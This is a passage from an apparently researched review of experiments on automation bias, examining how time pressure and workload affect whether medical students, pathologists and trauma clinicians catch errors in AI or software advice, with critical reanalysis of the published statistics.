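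Complexity did harm monitoring in Bailey and Scerbo's experiment. Participants supervised an automated system, either by looking at dials with the danger zone marked or by reading raw numbers and remembering the critical values for four measurements. They did worse with the numbers, because the added complexity made each fault harder to recognise. In the prescribing experiment, a complex case had more drugs to check, but checking each one still meant opening an entry in the drug reference.

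### Lower load among the students who missed errors

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera analysed the same students' data twice more. The first analysis, *The effect of cognitive load and task complexity on automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2018), examined whether high cognitive load had caused the errors. *Reduced Verification of Medication Alerts Increases Prescribing Errors* (2019) reports that students who made omission errors had experienced significantly lower load than those who did not, but does not give the size of the difference. For commission errors there was no difference in load. Students found complex cases significantly more demanding than simple ones, so the measure of load did respond to the amount of work.

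The 2019 analysis used the system's logs to examine verification, excluding the interrupted cases. Students opened the drug reference at least once in 65% of cases. Thirty-four of the 120 opened it in every case, and 11 never did. When the software was wrong, students who did not look up the dangerous drug were more likely to prescribe it, and those who did not look up the safe drug were more likely to follow the false warning. Fewer students looked up the dangerous drug when the software was wrong than when it was off, apparently because the lack of a warning reassured them.

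Students often prescribed wrongly even after opening the right reference entry. Among those who opened the entry for the dangerous drug, 46% still prescribed it when the software was wrong. Some of this could be the "looking but not seeing" that Manzey described, but 35% also prescribed it after opening the entry when the software was off, so many students probably did not understand that the entry applied to their patient. Among those who looked up the safe drug, 46% followed the false warning even though the reference contradicted it.

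Time spent on the reference shows the same pattern. These figures come from cases in which students opened it at least once:

| Comparison | Share of task time spent on the drug reference |
|---|---|
| Software off | 34.0% |
| Wrong alerts | 26.6% |
| Correct alerts | 18.2% |
| Students who made an omission error, and those who did not | 24.7% and 28.4% |
| With wrong alerts, students who made a commission error, and those who did not | 23.6% and 29.7% |
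| Complex cases, and simple ones | 19.5% and 33.6% |

Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera think reduced verification very likely caused errors. This is plausible, because someone who does not know that a drug is dangerous is unlikely to find out without looking it up. But the researchers did not randomly assign students to check more or less. More careful or knowledgeable students may have spent longer on the reference and also been better at spotting errors for other reasons. The difference in reading time between students who made errors and those who did not was also modest, at four to six percentage points.

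The lower share of time spent checking in complex cases is harder to interpret. Entering eight prescriptions takes longer than entering three, so the share would fall even if students read just as much. Combining the shares with the median time per case (2 minutes 45 seconds for simple cases, 5 minutes 25 seconds for complex ones) gives a very rough estimate of 55 seconds of reading in a simple case (about 18 per drug) and 63 in a complex one (about 8 per drug). The students apparently checked each drug less thoroughly when there were more drugs, although they had no time limit. Yet they were just as likely to open the entry that mattered, which may be why they made no more errors than in simple cases.

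The verification data suggest one explanation for the 2018 result. Looking up a drug, reading about it and comparing it with the patient's history takes effort. A student who relies on the absence of an alert skips these steps, which keeps her cognitive load low. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera favour a version of this explanation, describing automation bias as a shortcut taken by people who prefer quick, adequate thinking to slow, accurate thinking.

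The causation could also run the other way. A student who finds the task undemanding may pay little attention and so fail to check. A third factor could also produce both results, since a student who wrongly believes that she knows the drugs will find the case easy and see no reason to look anything up. Students who made errors with the software off showed the same pattern of low effort, but less strongly, so the software cannot have caused all of it. Load was no different for commission errors, even though those students had also checked less. The reason is unclear, but dealing with a warning may take some effort even for someone who then obeys it.

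Low load among students who missed errors does not mean that a busy physician is safer. Total load includes the effort a person puts into a prescription and the demands of everything else she has to do. The students had only one task, so low load meant they were putting little effort into it. An emergency physician with eight patients may have a high total load and still put little effort into checking one prescription, because the other seven patients need her. Parasuraman and Manzey describe this situation, but the prescribing experiment did not reproduce it. Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera acknowledge that their students faced neither time limits nor the competing demands of clinical work.

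### What the reviews conclude about load

Researchers who have reviewed the literature are more confident that load increases automation bias. For *Automation bias*, Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt (2011) searched several fields, with a focus on healthcare, and selected 74 of the 13,821 papers they found. They list workload, task complexity and time constraint among the influences on automation bias, and explain that all three strain people's cognitive resources. They also list trust, confidence and experience with the task.

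This list is a reasonable guide to what might matter, but it does not show that hurry makes clinicians miss more AI errors. Much of the research on automation bias comes from aviation and process control, where people supervise machines continuously and faults can disappear in seconds. Goddard and colleagues later tested part of the list in an experiment where general practitioners chose prescriptions before and after seeing advice. According to Lyell and colleagues, wrong advice caused a significant number of negative consultations, in which a doctor changes a correct decision to an incorrect one after seeing the advice. Without advice, the doctors were less accurate on difficult cases, but difficulty had no effect on commission errors.

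Lyell and Coiera published a second review in 2017, *Automation bias and verification complexity*, which found automation bias in some single tasks. Many researchers had thought it occurred only when people were doing several tasks at once. The review proposed that the bias depends on how hard it is to verify the automation's output. A person doing one task may fail to check if checking is complicated enough, and the demands of verifying several tasks add up. Lyell and Coiera concluded that automation bias appears to be associated with cognitive load, but noted that few studies had tested statistically whether people with automation did worse than a control group.

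The prescribing experiment partly supports this account. Students with only one task showed strong automation bias, which contradicts the older view. But when Lyell and colleagues increased the amount of information to verify, errors did not increase. The account could still hold if even the simple cases were hard enough to make students rely on the software, as Lyell, Magrabi and Coiera suggest. The high error rates in those cases are consistent with this explanation. To test it, researchers would need to include some cases that took almost no effort to verify and others that took much more than opening a drug reference.

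The difference between the volume of work and the difficulty of verification matters in emergency medicine because a physician may glance at an ECG tracing on a busy shift but not reconstruct a sepsis score even when there is time. This is an inference from the reviews, not a finding about emergency physicians, since the prescribing experiment used students with little experience of drugs or prescribing software.

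### When clinicians dismiss correct alerts

Overloaded clinicians can also make the opposite mistake of rejecting correct advice from software. Alert fatigue is the tendency to stop paying attention to alerts after seeing too many, especially unimportant or false ones. Doctors often override drug alerts, but this is not necessarily an error, because many alerts are irrelevant to the patient.

Dangerous prescriptions are rare, so even fairly accurate software can produce mostly false alerts. Suppose 20 of 1,000 prescriptions are dangerous, and the software flags 18 of them along with 10% of the safe ones. Of its 116 alerts, 98 are false. A doctor who dismisses all 116 without reading them will be right 84% of the time, but will also issue the 18 dangerous prescriptions that the software flagged.

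Dismissing a system's alerts and trusting it when it gives none are separate habits. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026), an experiment on avoiding drone collisions, draws on earlier research in which the first is a failure of compliance and the second is a matter of reliance. That research found that false alarms and misses affect compliance and reliance differently. It is still unclear whether this is because false alarms are more noticeable or do more damage to trust. Either way, a doctor who has learned to ignore a system's warnings may still assume a prescription is safe when no warning appears.

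The students in the prescribing experiment dismissed 7.5% of correct alerts in simple cases, 8.2% in interrupted ones and 9.2% in complex ones. The reasons they typed often concerned the drug's benefit or the patient's habits, such as "patient usual dose". The dismissal rates provide no evidence that load makes people dismiss correct warnings. But the students saw about one alert per case and only a handful in total, too few to cause alert fatigue.

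The system's design may also have discouraged students from dismissing alerts. They had to give a reason to override an alert, but could obey it by simply removing the drug. In a system that lets doctors close a warning with one click, dismissing it is easier than finding an alternative drug. Time pressure may well push people towards the easier response, leading them to follow wrong alerts in the first kind of system and dismiss correct ones in the second.

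Telling clinicians to be careful is unlikely to solve both problems. Walsh (2019), who worked for the publisher of a decision support product, acknowledged in *What happens when the robot makes a mistake* that clinicians might complain of mixed messages if told that the software will help them a great deal but that they cannot rely on it completely. The students in the prescribing experiment had received much the same message, and most of them still followed the false warnings.

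## Pathologists reading against a ten-second countdown

The medical students in the prescribing experiment had little experience and no deadline, whereas the participants in *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) were mostly specialists with more than 15 years' experience. They made estimates from microscope images with the help of a working AI, half of them against a countdown. The countdown did not make them change right answers to wrong ones more often. Rosbach and colleagues argue that it made these mistakes larger, but their evidence is weak.

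### Estimating tumour cells in ten seconds

Pathologists often have to estimate what percentage of the cells in a tissue sample are tumour cells. A laboratory needs enough tumour DNA to find mutations, and for direct DNA sequencing the threshold is 25% tumour cells. If a pathologist wrongly puts a sample above the threshold, the test may miss a mutation and the patient may get the wrong treatment. Counting the cells would be more accurate but takes too long, so pathologists estimate the percentage after a brief look.

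These estimates are unreliable even without AI or a deadline. *Automated tumor analysis for molecular profiling in lung cancer* compared two pathologists' estimates for 136 slides and found differences of more than 20 percentage points on 51 of them. In *Digital counting of tissue cells for molecular analysis*, estimates by two pathologists and a trainee all differed significantly from the true count, and the trainee was no less accurate than the pathologists.

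Rosbach and colleagues recruited 25 pathologists, two residents and one other member of pathology staff. Fifteen of the 28 had more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate on the screen. The AI detected and classified individual cells, and the researchers had trained it on only one of the study's three image collections. Its estimates were very accurate on about half of the images and often wrong on the rest, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. These errors were real, not planted by the researchers. Participants could check the AI directly by switching on coloured dots that marked how it had classified each cell.

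Half of the images in each round came with a ten-second countdown. Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024) explain how they chose this limit in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, a companion analysis of the same experiment. They calculated that entering an estimate takes about seven seconds, but pilot participants found that too short, so they used the fastest pilot participant's average time per image. A shrinking bar changed colour, and the image blurred when three-quarters of the time had gone. Participants could still answer after the countdown ended, so it mainly limited how long they could look at the image.

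| Measure | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error without AI, in percentage points | 13.6 | 15.3 |
| Average error with AI | 11.7 | 12.2 |
| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Average error in those 19 cases (standard deviation) | 19.4 (17.4) | 27.8 (20.7) |
| Reliance on the AI, from 0 to 1 | 0.48 | 0.54 |

Participants were more accurate with both the AI and the countdown than with neither. Some of this improvement may be due to practice, because the round with AI always came second and used the same images. The countdown itself did little harm. It increased the average error by 1.7 points when participants worked alone, which was statistically significant only in a one-sided test (p = 0.045), and by 0.5 points when they had the AI. Their confidence hardly changed, from 3.65 out of 5 without the countdown to 3.63 with it.

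Rosbach and colleagues explain their results by saying that time pressure strains people's cognitive resources, which makes people rely on the software. But they varied only the time available and whether the AI was available. They did not measure cognitive load, so its role is an assumption.

### Measuring how far people follow advice

The weight of advice, or the share of the distance from a first estimate to the advice that a person moves, normally lies between 0 and 1. It falls below 0 if she moves away from the advice and exceeds 1 if she goes past it. To keep every value between 0 and 1, Rosbach and colleagues used a different version, which they call reliance. The vertical bars mean that any minus sign is dropped:

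reliance = |final − first| ÷ (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

The two measures agree when the final estimate lies between the first estimate and the advice. Outside that range they differ, as in these invented cases, where the first estimate is always 30% and the AI's figure 10%.

| Final estimate | Weight of advice | Reliance |
|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 0 | 0 |
| 20% (halfway) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
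| 10% (full adoption) | 1 | 1 |
| 5% (past the advice) | 1.25 | 0.83 |
| 40% (away from the advice) | −0.5 | 0.25 |

In the last case, the pathologist moved away from the AI's figure, but her reliance is still 0.25 because any change in either direction counts as reliance.

Average reliance rose from 0.48 without the countdown to 0.54 with it (p = 0.017). The increase is small, and the published test result implies a 95% interval from about 0.01 to 0.11. For comparison, Rosbach and colleagues cite an average weight of advice of about 0.54 among general practitioners shown an algorithm's estimate of a patient's cancer risk, and about 0.3 in general research on how people take advice.

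Rosbach and colleagues also used a regression that keeps the direction of change, predicting the final estimate from the participant's first estimate and the AI's figure. With the countdown, the weight of the AI's figure rose from 0.41 to 0.48, while the weight of the first estimate fell from 0.57 to 0.50. This agrees with the reliance scores, though the researchers did not test whether the difference between the regressions with and without the countdown could be due to chance.

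If hurried pathologists did rely more on the AI, that may have been reasonable, because their own estimates were slightly worse under the countdown and the AI's figure therefore deserved more weight. The countdown also reduced their accuracy less when they had the AI than when they did not, although this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.46). Average reliance is therefore weak evidence of whether time pressure made anyone worse at catching errors. Testing that requires looking at the cases in which the AI was wrong.

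### How often the AI misled them, and how badly

Rosbach and colleagues measured the frequency of automation bias separately from its severity. For frequency, they counted negative consultations, in which a participant's first estimate was on the same side of the 25% threshold as the true value, but the AI's figure and the participant's final estimate were both on the wrong side. They measured severity as the average distance between these final estimates and the true values.

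The two can differ a great deal. Suppose a sample contains 30% tumour cells and two pathologists both estimated 28% on their own. After seeing an AI figure of 5%, one moves to 22% and the other to 8%. Each has made one negative consultation, but the first is wrong by 8 points and the second by 22. Both mistakes have the same result if the only question is whether to send the sample for direct sequencing, but the larger one could do more harm if a laboratory is choosing between tests with different thresholds.

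This direct test with experts found no increase in negative consultations under time pressure: there were 19 in the 280 assessments with the countdown and 19 in the 280 without. But these numbers are small. If the cases are treated as independent, the results are compatible with time pressure nearly halving or nearly doubling the rate. Rosbach and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

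The risk of being misled could also differ despite the equal counts. A participant can only be misled if her first estimate was correct, and each participant apparently saw a given image either under the countdown in both rounds or in neither. If time pressure made fewer first estimates correct, there were fewer chances to be misled, and 19 negative consultations would be a slightly higher share of those chances.

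The claim about severity rests on the same 38 cases. The average error was 27.8 points with the countdown and 19.4 without, a gap of 8.4. The standard deviations were about 20 points, so the gap has a standard error of about 6.2. A 95% interval would run from errors roughly 4 points smaller under the countdown to errors 21 points larger, and a gap of this size would often appear by chance. Rosbach and colleagues reported no significance test for the gap because they had too few cases for the tests they had planned.

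Even this calculation is probably too generous, since the 38 cases came from 28 people reading the same 20 images. Only images on which the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold could produce a negative consultation. If a few of the cases read under time pressure happened to involve the images with the largest AI errors, the average error would be larger even if time pressure had no effect.

Rosbach and colleagues attribute the 8.4-point gap to greater reliance on the AI, but reliance rose much too little to explain it. If the AI's figure is 50 points from a pathologist's first estimate, an extra 0.06 of reliance moves her final answer by 3 points. To move it by 8.4 points, the two figures would have to be 140 points apart, on a scale that ends at 100. The 0.06 is an average over all assessments, so this assumes that time pressure raised reliance about as much in the cases where pathologists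 were misled. Time pressure also made estimates 1.7 points worse without AI. Adding that to the 3 points still leaves almost half of the gap, which is most simply explained by chance.

Others have already repeated the claim as a finding. In *Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap*, Casu (2026) writes that hurried pathologists who followed wrong advice "did not just make an error; they made a bigger one." Casu is the chief medical officer of a company that makes AI software for pathology.

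### What the 7% means

The 38 negative consultations are about 7% of all 560 assessments with AI. Casu mistakenly describes this as 7 of every 100 cases in which a pathologist had first reached the right conclusion. The 560 include assessments in which the AI could not have turned a right answer into a wrong one, because the AI was right or the participant was wrong from the start.

Negative consultations must make up a higher share of the real chances to be misled, possibly much higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the AI was on the wrong side of the threshold for 6 of the 20 images, which gives 168 assessments. If participants had first been right in 120 of these, the 38 negative consultations would be 32% of their chances to be misled, compared with 7% of all assessments. The share of chances to be misled is the relevant measure of how well experts resist wrong advice.

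The 7% rate per assessment depends on how often the software is wrong as well as on how people respond to it. Experts who rarely follow wrong advice could have the same rate as experts who often follow it, if the first group's software was wrong more often. So it means little that 7% falls within the range of 6% to 11% that Rosbach and colleagues take from the review by Goddard and colleagues, although they see the match as a sign that automation bias is similar across medical specialties.

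In 29 other cases, a participant moved from the wrong side of the threshold to the right side after seeing a correct figure from the AI. That is fewer than the 38 changes for the worse, even though the AI reduced the average error. A tool can bring most estimates closer to the truth and still do net harm to decisions that depend on a threshold, if its errors are concentrated near that threshold. With numbers this small, however, the difference could easily be due to chance.

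### The missing second look

No group in the experiment estimated the percentages twice without AI. This is the experiment's most serious weakness, because people often give a different answer when they repeat this kind of estimate. In *Evaluation of the proliferation marker Ki-67 in gliomas*, two pathologists twice estimated the percentage of dividing cells in each of 20 brain tumours. One pathologist put 13 of the tumours in the same category both times, and the other only 8.

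Ordinary inconsistency can look like automation bias. A pathologist who estimates 28% in the first round might well estimate 23% two weeks later without any help. If the AI's figure was 15% and the true value is 30%, her change counts as a negative consultation even if she ignored the AI. Inconsistency probably accounts for some of the 38 cases and some of the 29 improvements.

A rough correction is possible with the data Rosbach and colleagues have published. Sometimes a participant will have moved from the right side of the threshold to the wrong side even though the AI's figure was on the right side. Following the AI cannot explain these changes, so their frequency would roughly indicate how many negative consultations to expect from inconsistency alone. The comparison would have to use images equally close to the threshold, since a small variation in a participant's estimate changes the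 answer only near it.

Inconsistent estimates also inflate the reliance scores. Suppose a pathologist ignores the AI. Her first estimate is 30%, the AI's figure is 10%, and her second estimate is equally likely to be 6 points higher or lower than her first. Her average weight of advice is correctly 0, but her average reliance is 0.24. If the countdown makes her second estimate vary by 8 points instead of 6, her average reliance rises to 0.31, even though she still ignores the AI. This increase of 0.07 is about as large as the one Rosbach and colleagues measured.

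The regression is less vulnerable to this problem but not free of it. When someone's first estimate is far off, a second look will tend to bring it closer to the truth, which is often close to the AI's figure. The regression will then attribute to the AI some of an improvement that would have happened anyway.

The same difficulty weakens the evidence that experts can tell right advice from wrong. The AI's estimate had a weight of 0.74 in the final answer when it was closer to the truth than the participant's first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. This gap is large enough that participants were probably judging, to some extent, when to listen, and the coloured dots may have helped them. But the AI is most likely to have been closer when the first estimate was an unlucky miss, and then a second look alone would have moved the answer in the AI's direction. The experiment cannot show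 how much of the gap reflects good judgement. Rosbach and colleagues also did not report these weights separately for hurried and unhurried assessments, which would have come closer to testing whether hurry reduces sensitivity.

### Experience and confidence

More experienced participants relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted participants into four groups, from under 5 years' experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step up in experience (95% interval 0.02 to 0.09). The total difference between the least and most experienced groups was 0.18, three times the effect of the countdown. But only two participants had less than 5 years' experience, so the result depends mostly on differences among those with 5 or more.

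Experienced participants' lower reliance on the AI does not show that experience protects against wrong advice, because relying less means ignoring more of the advice, whether it is right or wrong. Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may make too little use of accurate advice. They did not report whether experienced participants had fewer negative consultations. Their analysis of experience also left out the countdown, so it cannot show whether time pressure affects experts less than beginners.

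Participants who were more confident in their unaided estimates relied on the AI slightly less, a borderline significant result (p = 0.050). Those who were more confident in their final estimates had relied on it more. Rosbach and colleagues suggest that feeling reassured by the AI makes people follow it. But participants rated their confidence after answering, so matching the AI's answer could equally have made them more confident.

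### When the AI repeats the expert's mistake

Negative consultations leave out cases in which the expert was wrong before she saw the AI's output. In their companion analysis, Rosbach and colleagues examined the danger that the AI makes the same mistake as the expert and so appears to confirm it. They treat this as a form of confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. It matters for catching errors because a person who agrees with the software has no reason to suspect it.

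Rosbach and colleagues selected 216 assessments in which the participant's first estimate, the AI's estimate and the final estimate were all too high or all too low, and the final estimate was more than 5 points off. For each extra point between the first estimate and the AI's, the final estimate was 0.61 points further from the AI's. This increase was 0.65 points without the countdown and 0.56 with it. They had expected time pressure to strengthen confirmation bias but concluded that it had weakened the bias.

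But this result may be the increase in reliance measured another way. Suppose a pathologist always moves 35% of the way to the AI's figure, whether or not she agrees with it. Her final estimate will always be 65% as far from that figure as her first one, which gives a coefficient of 0.65 without any confirmation bias. If she moves 44% of the way under time pressure, the coefficient falls to 0.56. Rosbach and colleagues recognised that moving a fixed fraction of the way could produce the basic pattern, and ran a second analysis to rule this out, but they did not split it by time pressure. The difference between 0.65 and 0.56 is also only about 1.4 standard errors.

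The second analysis provides modest evidence for confirmation bias in general. The AI had a weight of 0.60 when its figure was within 15 points of the participant's own wrong estimate and 0.43 when it was further away, a difference of about one standard error. The first weight is very uncertain because it comes from 78 cases and the influence of two numbers that are close together is hard to separate. Participants were also more confident when the AI was close to their own estimate (3.87 out of 5, against 3.24).

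### From the microscope to the emergency department

Within emergency work, the task most resembles reading an ECG or X-ray with a machine's interpretation beside it. The physician has the evidence in front of her, makes a quick visual judgement, and draws on experience to recognise what she sees. For such tasks, the experiment gives some reason to think that a short deadline will not greatly increase the number of machine errors that experts miss. It is weaker evidence about a sepsis score or a drug dose, which a physician may need to check by opening the chart or asking someone. The participants could do neither, so the experiment could not test whether hurry makes people skip those checks.

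The distinction between frequency and severity applies more directly to emergency medicine. If an AI leads an emergency physician to raise her estimate of a patient's risk from 1% to 3%, she may admit the patient instead of discharging them, while a rise from 40% to 60% may not change her decision. For decisions like this, what matters is how often the advice moves an estimate across the threshold for action. With a drug dose, the size of the error matters as well, since a tenfold overdose is more dangerous than a small one.

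The time pressure in the experiment also differed from that in an emergency department. Rosbach and colleagues point out that pathologists are normally short of time because many samples are waiting, not because each one is timed. The same is true of emergency physicians and their patients. The participants had one task, no interruptions and nothing to remember from the previous image, and there was no penalty for answering late or harm to anyone from a wrong answer. They might have relied on the AI more if they had been tired and responsible for several patients, or less if a mistake could have killed someone. Experiments with lay people do not settle the question, since some found that time pressure increased reliance on software and others found that it reduced it.

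Finally, the AI was substantially wrong on about half of the images. The pathologists could have noticed this within a few minutes, which would have given them good reason to keep checking. Tools in clinical use should be wrong much less often, and in earlier monitoring experiments people were worse at catching failures when the automation was more reliable. The pathologists may therefore have been more alert to errors than a physician would be with a tool that had been right all week.

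## Trauma decisions against the clock, and whether advice comes first or last

Emergency physicians may have only minutes to decide whether a badly injured patient needs blood or brain surgery. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) gave clinicians such decisions against a running clock, with a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The wrong recommendations misled few clinicians, mainly because most had already answered when a recommendation appeared. In experiments with lay people, time pressure generally made wrong advice harder to resist when people saw it before forming their own judgement. It is less clear that time pressure makes people stick to their own judgement when they form it before seeing the advice.

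### Twelve injured children

The 35 participants came from six American hospital systems. Twenty worked in surgery (16 of them residents), ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care. Each watched 12 videos based on real cases at a children's hospital in Washington. A voice gave the ambulance crew's report and then the findings of the examination, while a monitor showed the child's vital signs. Participants had to say whether the child needed each of five life-saving interventions. Mastrianni and colleagues analysed two of these, blood transfusion and neurosurgery. The spoken report lasted 91 seconds on average, and participants had another 30 seconds after it ended. They could answer at any point and change their answers.

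Three of the videos came without AI support. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted the abnormal ones. The remaining six had the same display, but when the report ended it also showed a risk estimate and a recommendation for or against each of the two interventions. The researchers set these recommendations themselves, and 3 of the 12 that each participant saw were deliberately wrong. They told participants that the system could make mistakes, but not how often. They excluded one person who had technical problems, which left 34 participants and 816 decisions.

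The time limit may not have put participants under much pressure, since they ran out of time in only 8 of the 816 decisions. In about half of the decisions, they chose their first answer after the ambulance report and the first vital signs but before the examination findings. They changed their first answer in only 11%. The time limit may have hurried them, or trauma clinicians may form a view early anyway. No group worked without a time limit, so the experiment shows how clinicians used advice under time limits but cannot show what effect the limits had.

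### The 102 wrong recommendations

Wrong recommendations accompanied 102 decisions and correct ones accompanied 306. The table follows each group.

| What happened | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant finished the case before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
| Already right, kept the answer | 88 | 29 |
| Changed from wrong to right | 15 | 1 |
| First answered afterwards, and was right | 29 | 6 |
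| Already wrong, kept the answer | 51 | 26 |
| Changed from right to wrong, or first answered afterwards and was wrong | 18 | 8 |
| Gave no answer in time | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

Participants saw the wrong recommendation in 71 decisions and gave a wrong final answer in 34 of them. In 26 of the 34, the participant had chosen the wrong answer before the advice appeared and then kept it, so at most 8 of the wrong answers could have originated with the advice. Counting all 34 would therefore overstate how often wrong advice misled clinicians. In 2 of the 8, the participant changed a right answer to a wrong one, which is a negative consultation. In the other 6, the participant had not answered before seeing the recommendation, and some of these answers would probably have been wrong anyway because the cases were hard.

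The two negative consultations came from 31 decisions in which the participant had been right before seeing wrong advice. That is a rate of 6%, but with so few cases the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 21%.

Wrong advice may also have done harm by reassuring participants who were already wrong. Participants corrected a wrong answer in 15 of 66 decisions when a correct recommendation contradicted it, but in 1 of 27 when a wrong recommendation agreed with it. They might have reconsidered some of the other 26 answers if they had seen no recommendation, but the experiment did not measure how often participants did so unprompted.

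Mastrianni and colleagues report 69 wrong answers after correct advice but account for only 66: 51 that participants already held and 15 in which they switched to a wrong answer. Their breakdown for wrong advice also includes participants who first answered after seeing it, so they probably omitted this category for correct advice and put the 15 in the wrong one. Taken literally, the figures would mean that correct advice turned right answers into wrong ones more often than wrong advice did. The counts for wrong advice add up, so the problem does not affect the figure of at most 8.

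Participants also missed correct advice in 103 of 306 decisions, about a third, because they had already moved on to the next case. They missed wrong advice almost as often (31 of 102), since they could not know which kind was coming. Those participants still had time on the clock, which suggests that hurry was not the cause. They may have felt sure of their answers or simply wanted to finish.

### What the recommendations added

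Participants' odds of a right answer were 1.80 times as high with recommendations as without AI support (95% interval 1.21 to 2.70). This difference combines the effects of the recommendations and the display of findings. When findings were displayed in both conditions, the odds were 1.44 times as high with recommendations as without, but the interval (0.96 to 2.14) is compatible with no effect.

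Some of the advantage was present before any recommendation appeared. When participants chose their final answer while the voice was still speaking, they were right 64% of the time in the cases with recommendations, against 55% with the display alone and 56% with no support. The two displays were identical at that point. Some participants changed a wrong early answer after seeing advice, which removed those errors from the early group, but based on the published counts this explains only about two percentage points of the gap. The rest could be due to chance or to differences between the cases. The odds ratio of 1.80 may therefore overstate the effect of the recommendations.

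Mastrianni and colleagues also found no detectable difference in accuracy between decisions with correct and wrong recommendations (p = 0.47). This doesn't show that clinicians catch bad advice, because the test included 134 decisions in which participants never saw the recommendation, and in most of the others they had answered before it appeared. When participants saw the recommendation, they were right in 65% of decisions with correct advice and 51% with wrong advice. Part of that gap may be due to case difficulty, because the researchers gave wrong advice only on borderline cases, where their risk model's predictions were uncertain.

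Those borderline cases also limit what we can learn from the experiment about catching errors. Participants without AI support were right only 56% of the time on a yes-or-no question, so they often had little basis for overruling advice. For neurosurgery, the "right" answer was whatever the child had actually received, and another surgeon might have decided differently. The experiment included no obvious errors, such as a recommendation to transfuse a child with no sign of bleeding, which clinicians may find much easier to reject.

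Eighteen participants said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. An emergency physician found it useful when a recommendation prompted a "step back", even if the AI was wrong. Another reported changing some answers without knowing whether the changes were right. A surgical resident thought that doctors "quickly start to anchor on the AI unconsciously" and that juniors might be more afraid to contradict it. The accuracy data do not settle the point about juniors. Mastrianni and colleagues accounted for whether participants were still in training, but did not list it among the factors associated with accuracy.

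### When the advice comes first

In the trauma experiment, the advice came last, but many real tools give it first. An ECG machine, for example, prints its interpretation above the tracing. Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, tested how time affects people who see the AI's answer together with the evidence. They drew on an older theory of anchoring, which holds that people start from the first answer they see and adjust away from it until they reach a plausible one. Adjustment takes effort, so people with less time should stop closer to the first answer.

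Rastogi and colleagues asked 47 online workers to predict whether students would pass or fail a course, using ten facts such as absences and past failures. The workers practised on 15 students and learned that the AI was 85% accurate. They then had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds to judge each of 36 more students, with the AI's prediction on the screen. The researchers had reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions, choosing cases where the workers should have been able to notice the error.

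Participants rejected 48% of these reversed predictions when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. The fitted trend was a rise of about 15 percentage points, with an interval from less than 2 to 27. On the other 28 students, they disagreed with the AI only about 10% of the time, whatever the time limit. This suggests that extra time helped them reject the planted errors without making them more suspicious in general. But the AI was also wrong about 7 of those 28 students. Participants disagreed with fewer than three of the 28 predictions on average, so they must have missed more than half of those seven errors.

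More agreement with the AI need not mean that people trusted it more. Rastogi and colleagues describe biased judgement with a formula:

odds of a conclusion = (odds from the evidence)^α × (odds from the AI)^β × (prior odds)^γ

A person who weighs everything correctly has all three exponents at 1. Anchoring on the AI means a β above 1, and clinging to an earlier belief means a γ above 1. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI's recommendation raises the odds that a patient needs blood by a factor of 3, and the examination lowers them by a factor of 6. A doctor who starts from even odds should reach odds of 3 × 1/6, or 0.5, and reject the advice. If she gives the AI double weight (β = 2), she reaches 1.5 and follows it. But if hurry makes her take in only half of what the examination shows (α = 0.5), she reaches about 1.2 and makes the same mistake with β still at 1.

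The experiment measured only agreement, so its results cannot distinguish these two causes. If doctors give the AI's answer too much weight, hiding it at first may help. If hurried doctors are not taking in the examination findings, a clearer summary of them might help more.

A second experiment, with 479 people, gives less reason to expect that more time would solve the problem. This time the AI used only seven of the ten facts, so participants had information that it lacked. On cases where the AI was wrong and had low confidence, a group that had 25 seconds and worked without the AI was right 61.8% of the time. A group that had the same time and saw the AI's prediction was right 37.5% of the time, and groups that saw it but had 17.5 seconds on average were right just over 36% of the time. Seeing the advice therefore lowered accuracy by about 24 percentage points, and the extra time recovered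 about one.

Accuracy rose to 43.8% when participants had the extra time and also saw that the AI's confidence was low. No group saw the confidence label without the extra time, so it is unclear whether the label would have worked alone. The label also could not help participants catch errors when the AI's confidence was high.

One result in the second experiment went in the opposite direction. When the AI was confident, participants who had only 10 seconds agreed with it in 84% of cases, compared with about 88% in the groups that averaged 17.5 seconds. Rastogi and colleagues suggest that the participants with 10 seconds had come to distrust the AI because they got more time only when it was unsure.

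### When one's own judgement comes first

Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023), in *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, reversed the order by having participants answer before they saw the AI's suggestion. The tasks were estimating quantities and solving spatial puzzles. The researchers separately varied the time for giving the first answer and the time for considering the AI's suggestion. Participants generally kept their first answers, but they were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to consider its suggestion. The effect of the time for the first answer depended on the task.

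In this order, people followed the advice less when they were rushed after it appeared. They may just have had no time to change their minds, so this does not mean that they caught more errors.

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, compared giving advice first with giving it last. Online participants prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens using a set of written rules. Some saw the AI's recommendation alongside each case, while others answered first, then saw the recommendation and could revise. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an acceptable but inferior one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The study measured over-reliance as the share of inferior and wrong recommendations that a participant's final answer matched.

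Time pressure came from two timers, one for the whole session and one that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time ran out. Participants who answered first then had a suggested 20 seconds to reconsider. Participants could overrun these limits. In the second and larger experiment, each of the 316 participants worked either with timers throughout or without them.

| Second experiment | Over-reliance, no timers and timers | Accuracy, no timers and timers | Seconds per puzzle, no timers and timers |
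|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | 66% and 51% | 86 and 44 |
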